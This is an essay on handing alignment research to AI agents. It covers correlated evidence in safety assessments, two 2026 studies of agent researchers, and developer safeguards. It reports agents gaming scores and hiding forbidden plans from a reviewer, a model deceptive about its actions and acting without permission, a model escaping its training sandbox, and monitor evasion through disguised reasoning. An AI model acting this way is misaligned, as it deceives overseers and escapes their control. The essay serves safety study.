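Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading plan for handing the work over. A developer first confirms that its current agents are not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents then help researchers study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, and they help assess the generation after that.

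Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside the possibility that the plan fails because the first agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model.

### Why mistakes would survive review

Researchers can run a benchmark to check whether training made a model more capable, but they can't safely test whether it would cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity and watching. They instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real model. That judgement is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Work that looks well defined contains similar judgements. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad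 behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Training on reviewers' approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. At first they catch half of all the mistakes. If training removes the ones they caught, one obvious mistake and nine subtle ones remain. The reports have improved, but the same reviewers now catch only 18 per cent of the mistakes that are left. The outcome is worse if the agent also learns to make new subtle mistakes, because reviewers usually miss them and approve the work.

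Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and they may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow. If agents start to design the measures of success themselves, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

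These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure it. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, and Bowkis and colleagues don't compare how many mistakes reviewers miss in human and AI research. They also accept that many errors in current models' research are fairly easy to catch.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. They give no numbers, but a simple numerical example shows how large the effect could be.

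Suppose the developer starts with a 20 per cent chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper describes a different test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming agent passes each test half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability that this agent is scheming falls to

(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

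or about one in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is, a scheming agent passes every test. The chance of a scheming agent passing all ten is then

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the agent is scheming is about 2.5 per cent, or one in 41. A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, although each paper reported its own experiment correctly.

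Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower the risk only from 2.46 to 2.44 per cent, while one equally good test that didn't depend on the theory would halve it.

The result depends almost entirely on the chance that the theory is wrong. A 1 per cent chance gives a probability of scheming of about 0.3 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance gives about 7 per cent. None of the ten experiments measures this chance, so someone has to estimate it, and reviewers may find that estimate as hard to judge as the original question.

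A developer who notices the shared theory can allow for it. Some connections between papers are easy to notice, such as using the same technique to examine a model's internal activity. Others may go unnoticed until a shared assumption fails. For instance, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do so, all their conclusions become doubtful at once. AI authors could add more connections because they share weights and training data. Even models from different companies often made the same mistakes in Kohli's test.

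Choosing a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead carry out a small number of new studies designed to capture the findings of the larger body of research. The agent would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have less to read, but the first agent could score well by reproducing a mistake that all the original papers shared.

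### Whether anyone would notice in time

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as they did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think alignment research lacks a safe way to correct itself, because an over-optimistic assessment is tested by deploying a misaligned AI.

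This seems too pessimistic for current models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

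That correction was possible because people saw the failures and could still withdraw the model. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to spot, partly because the models write down their intentions. They worry about a model capable enough to hide its intentions, or to do irreversible damage the first time it fails. Their argument is much weaker if smaller, visible failures come before serious ones, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

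### Automated research with a score

AI agents can already do useful alignment research when they get good feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of AI models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on ways to retrain a small model. Each method was used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

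The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero. This forced the agents to look for changes that worked across several tests. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

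For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. On sycophancy, two runs of the full system achieved 23 and 29 per cent of the possible improvement.

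Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents, which could try a method, see the score and try again, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Each of the agents' winning results was the best of roughly 150.

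Even with this much feedback, the choice of measure mattered. Agents that worked towards only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. In a separate run on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more novel methods. The winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs, but worse in the Petri audit.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten cases they built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers detected no cheating in the winning methods. But Opus 4.8 confirmed the 39 cases, so the count leaves out any cheating that the model failed to recognise in its own work.

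A further experiment came closer to the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score throughout, so the score probably overstates how well its best attempt worked.

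### Automated research without a score

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

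The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small tests, some on data they had made up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few unsuccessful methods and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

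The agents could get feedback during the work by sending drafts to AI reviewers. One agent's own review process never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When one external AI reviewer was more generous than the others, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

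Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents tended to drop attractive claims that the evidence went against. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same weaknesses, so the weaknesses are not specific to one model. Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

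### How far feedback explains the difference

Feedback probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies. Chen and colleagues' agents soon found out whether a method had raised the score, and could move on if it hadn't. The agents in the other study had to decide whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small, and they often decided badly. A difference between models can't explain the contrast, since both studies used Opus 4.8.

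However, those agents failed to use much of the feedback they had. A more accurate reviewer might not have helped an agent that answered every objection with another caveat. Training may have given models far more practice at raising a score than at rethinking a project, but neither study tests this.

The two sets of agents also had to meet different standards. One set had to improve a small model's behaviour, and mostly adapted published methods. Ninety-eight per cent of their proposals on sycophancy were versions of the same approach. The other set had to contribute something new enough for a leading conference, and produced one paper per question for review instead of 150 scored attempts. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same research question with and without a score.

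In both studies, reviewers who had spent months on the same questions noticed what was wrong with the papers, so the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear did not occur. Ordinary reviewing is less dependable. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The rejected AI papers show that experts can recognise weak research, but not that they would catch a mistake in otherwise strong research.

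### Whether evaluation can keep up

Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that optimisation favours what people can measure. The two studies fit his warning, since the agents made rapid progress on faults with a benchmark and little on questions without one. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about their own approach. New or rare faults may have no benchmark, and others may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

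Leike thinks developers can extend evaluation in steps. In a 2024 talk, he proposed an automated alignment researcher only slightly more capable than people, and aligned just well enough for them to trust its work. People would first train it on examples of their own research, then judge the research it produced. He expects this to work because "evaluation is easier than generation, in particular for alignment research". AI assistants and weak-to-strong generalisation would extend this training, and the system would help to align its successors.

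The rejected papers offer some evidence that criticism is easier than research, because AI reviewers identified flaws that the agents couldn't fix. But every draft was poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

Leike also argues that getting models to use their full abilities would help against deception. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to hide, a monitor as capable as the agent should catch it, provided the monitor uses its full abilities. He concedes that a deceptive model could behave well on most tasks and misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose. The monitor would have little to detect until then.

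Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with him for the view that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on other work, including tasks that are hard to supervise. This could happen if the training tasks are so varied that general good judgement is the easiest way to succeed at all of them. Opus 4.8 had apparently not developed such judgement, since it was good at engineering but poor at interpreting its experiments. That is weak evidence about later models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. Even if Amodei is right, a developer would need a way to confirm that the improvement had carried over to hard-to-supervise tasks.

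### What developers do now

Developers have started adding safeguards that don't depend on training having worked. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved.

The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Anthropic had published outlines of such arguments in 2024. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous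 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Some proposals try to improve the feedback itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes a plan for agents and people to check training tasks for flaws, and for graders to penalise models that exploit them. Automatic graders would not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. When the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, the model has less incentive to distort it, so it is more useful to monitors as evidence.

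Other proposals concern the people who approve a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that another member of staff would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the safety case. The team would have to respond, and each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. As in debate, this gives someone a reason to look for mistakes, but it may not expose an assumption that everyone at the company shares.

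Bad test results have stopped at least one release, that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Existing tests could measure these faults, so the decision shows that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but not how it would discover a fault its tests don't cover.

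By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also said that OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so relies heavily on sandboxes during training, which restrict what a model can reach. The company trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures give developers a better chance of correcting a mistaken assessment before it does damage.

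Containment can fail as well. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to get limited internet access. The incident halted training and evaluation of the most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, but a person or a monitor must first notice the problem.

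Outside assessors could catch assumptions that a company's own staff share. Anthropic has pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity. Because the methods differ, one mistaken assumption is less likely to affect all the results.

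The assessors will still depend on OpenAI for much of their evidence. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence limits what readers can conclude and list the questions it could not assess.
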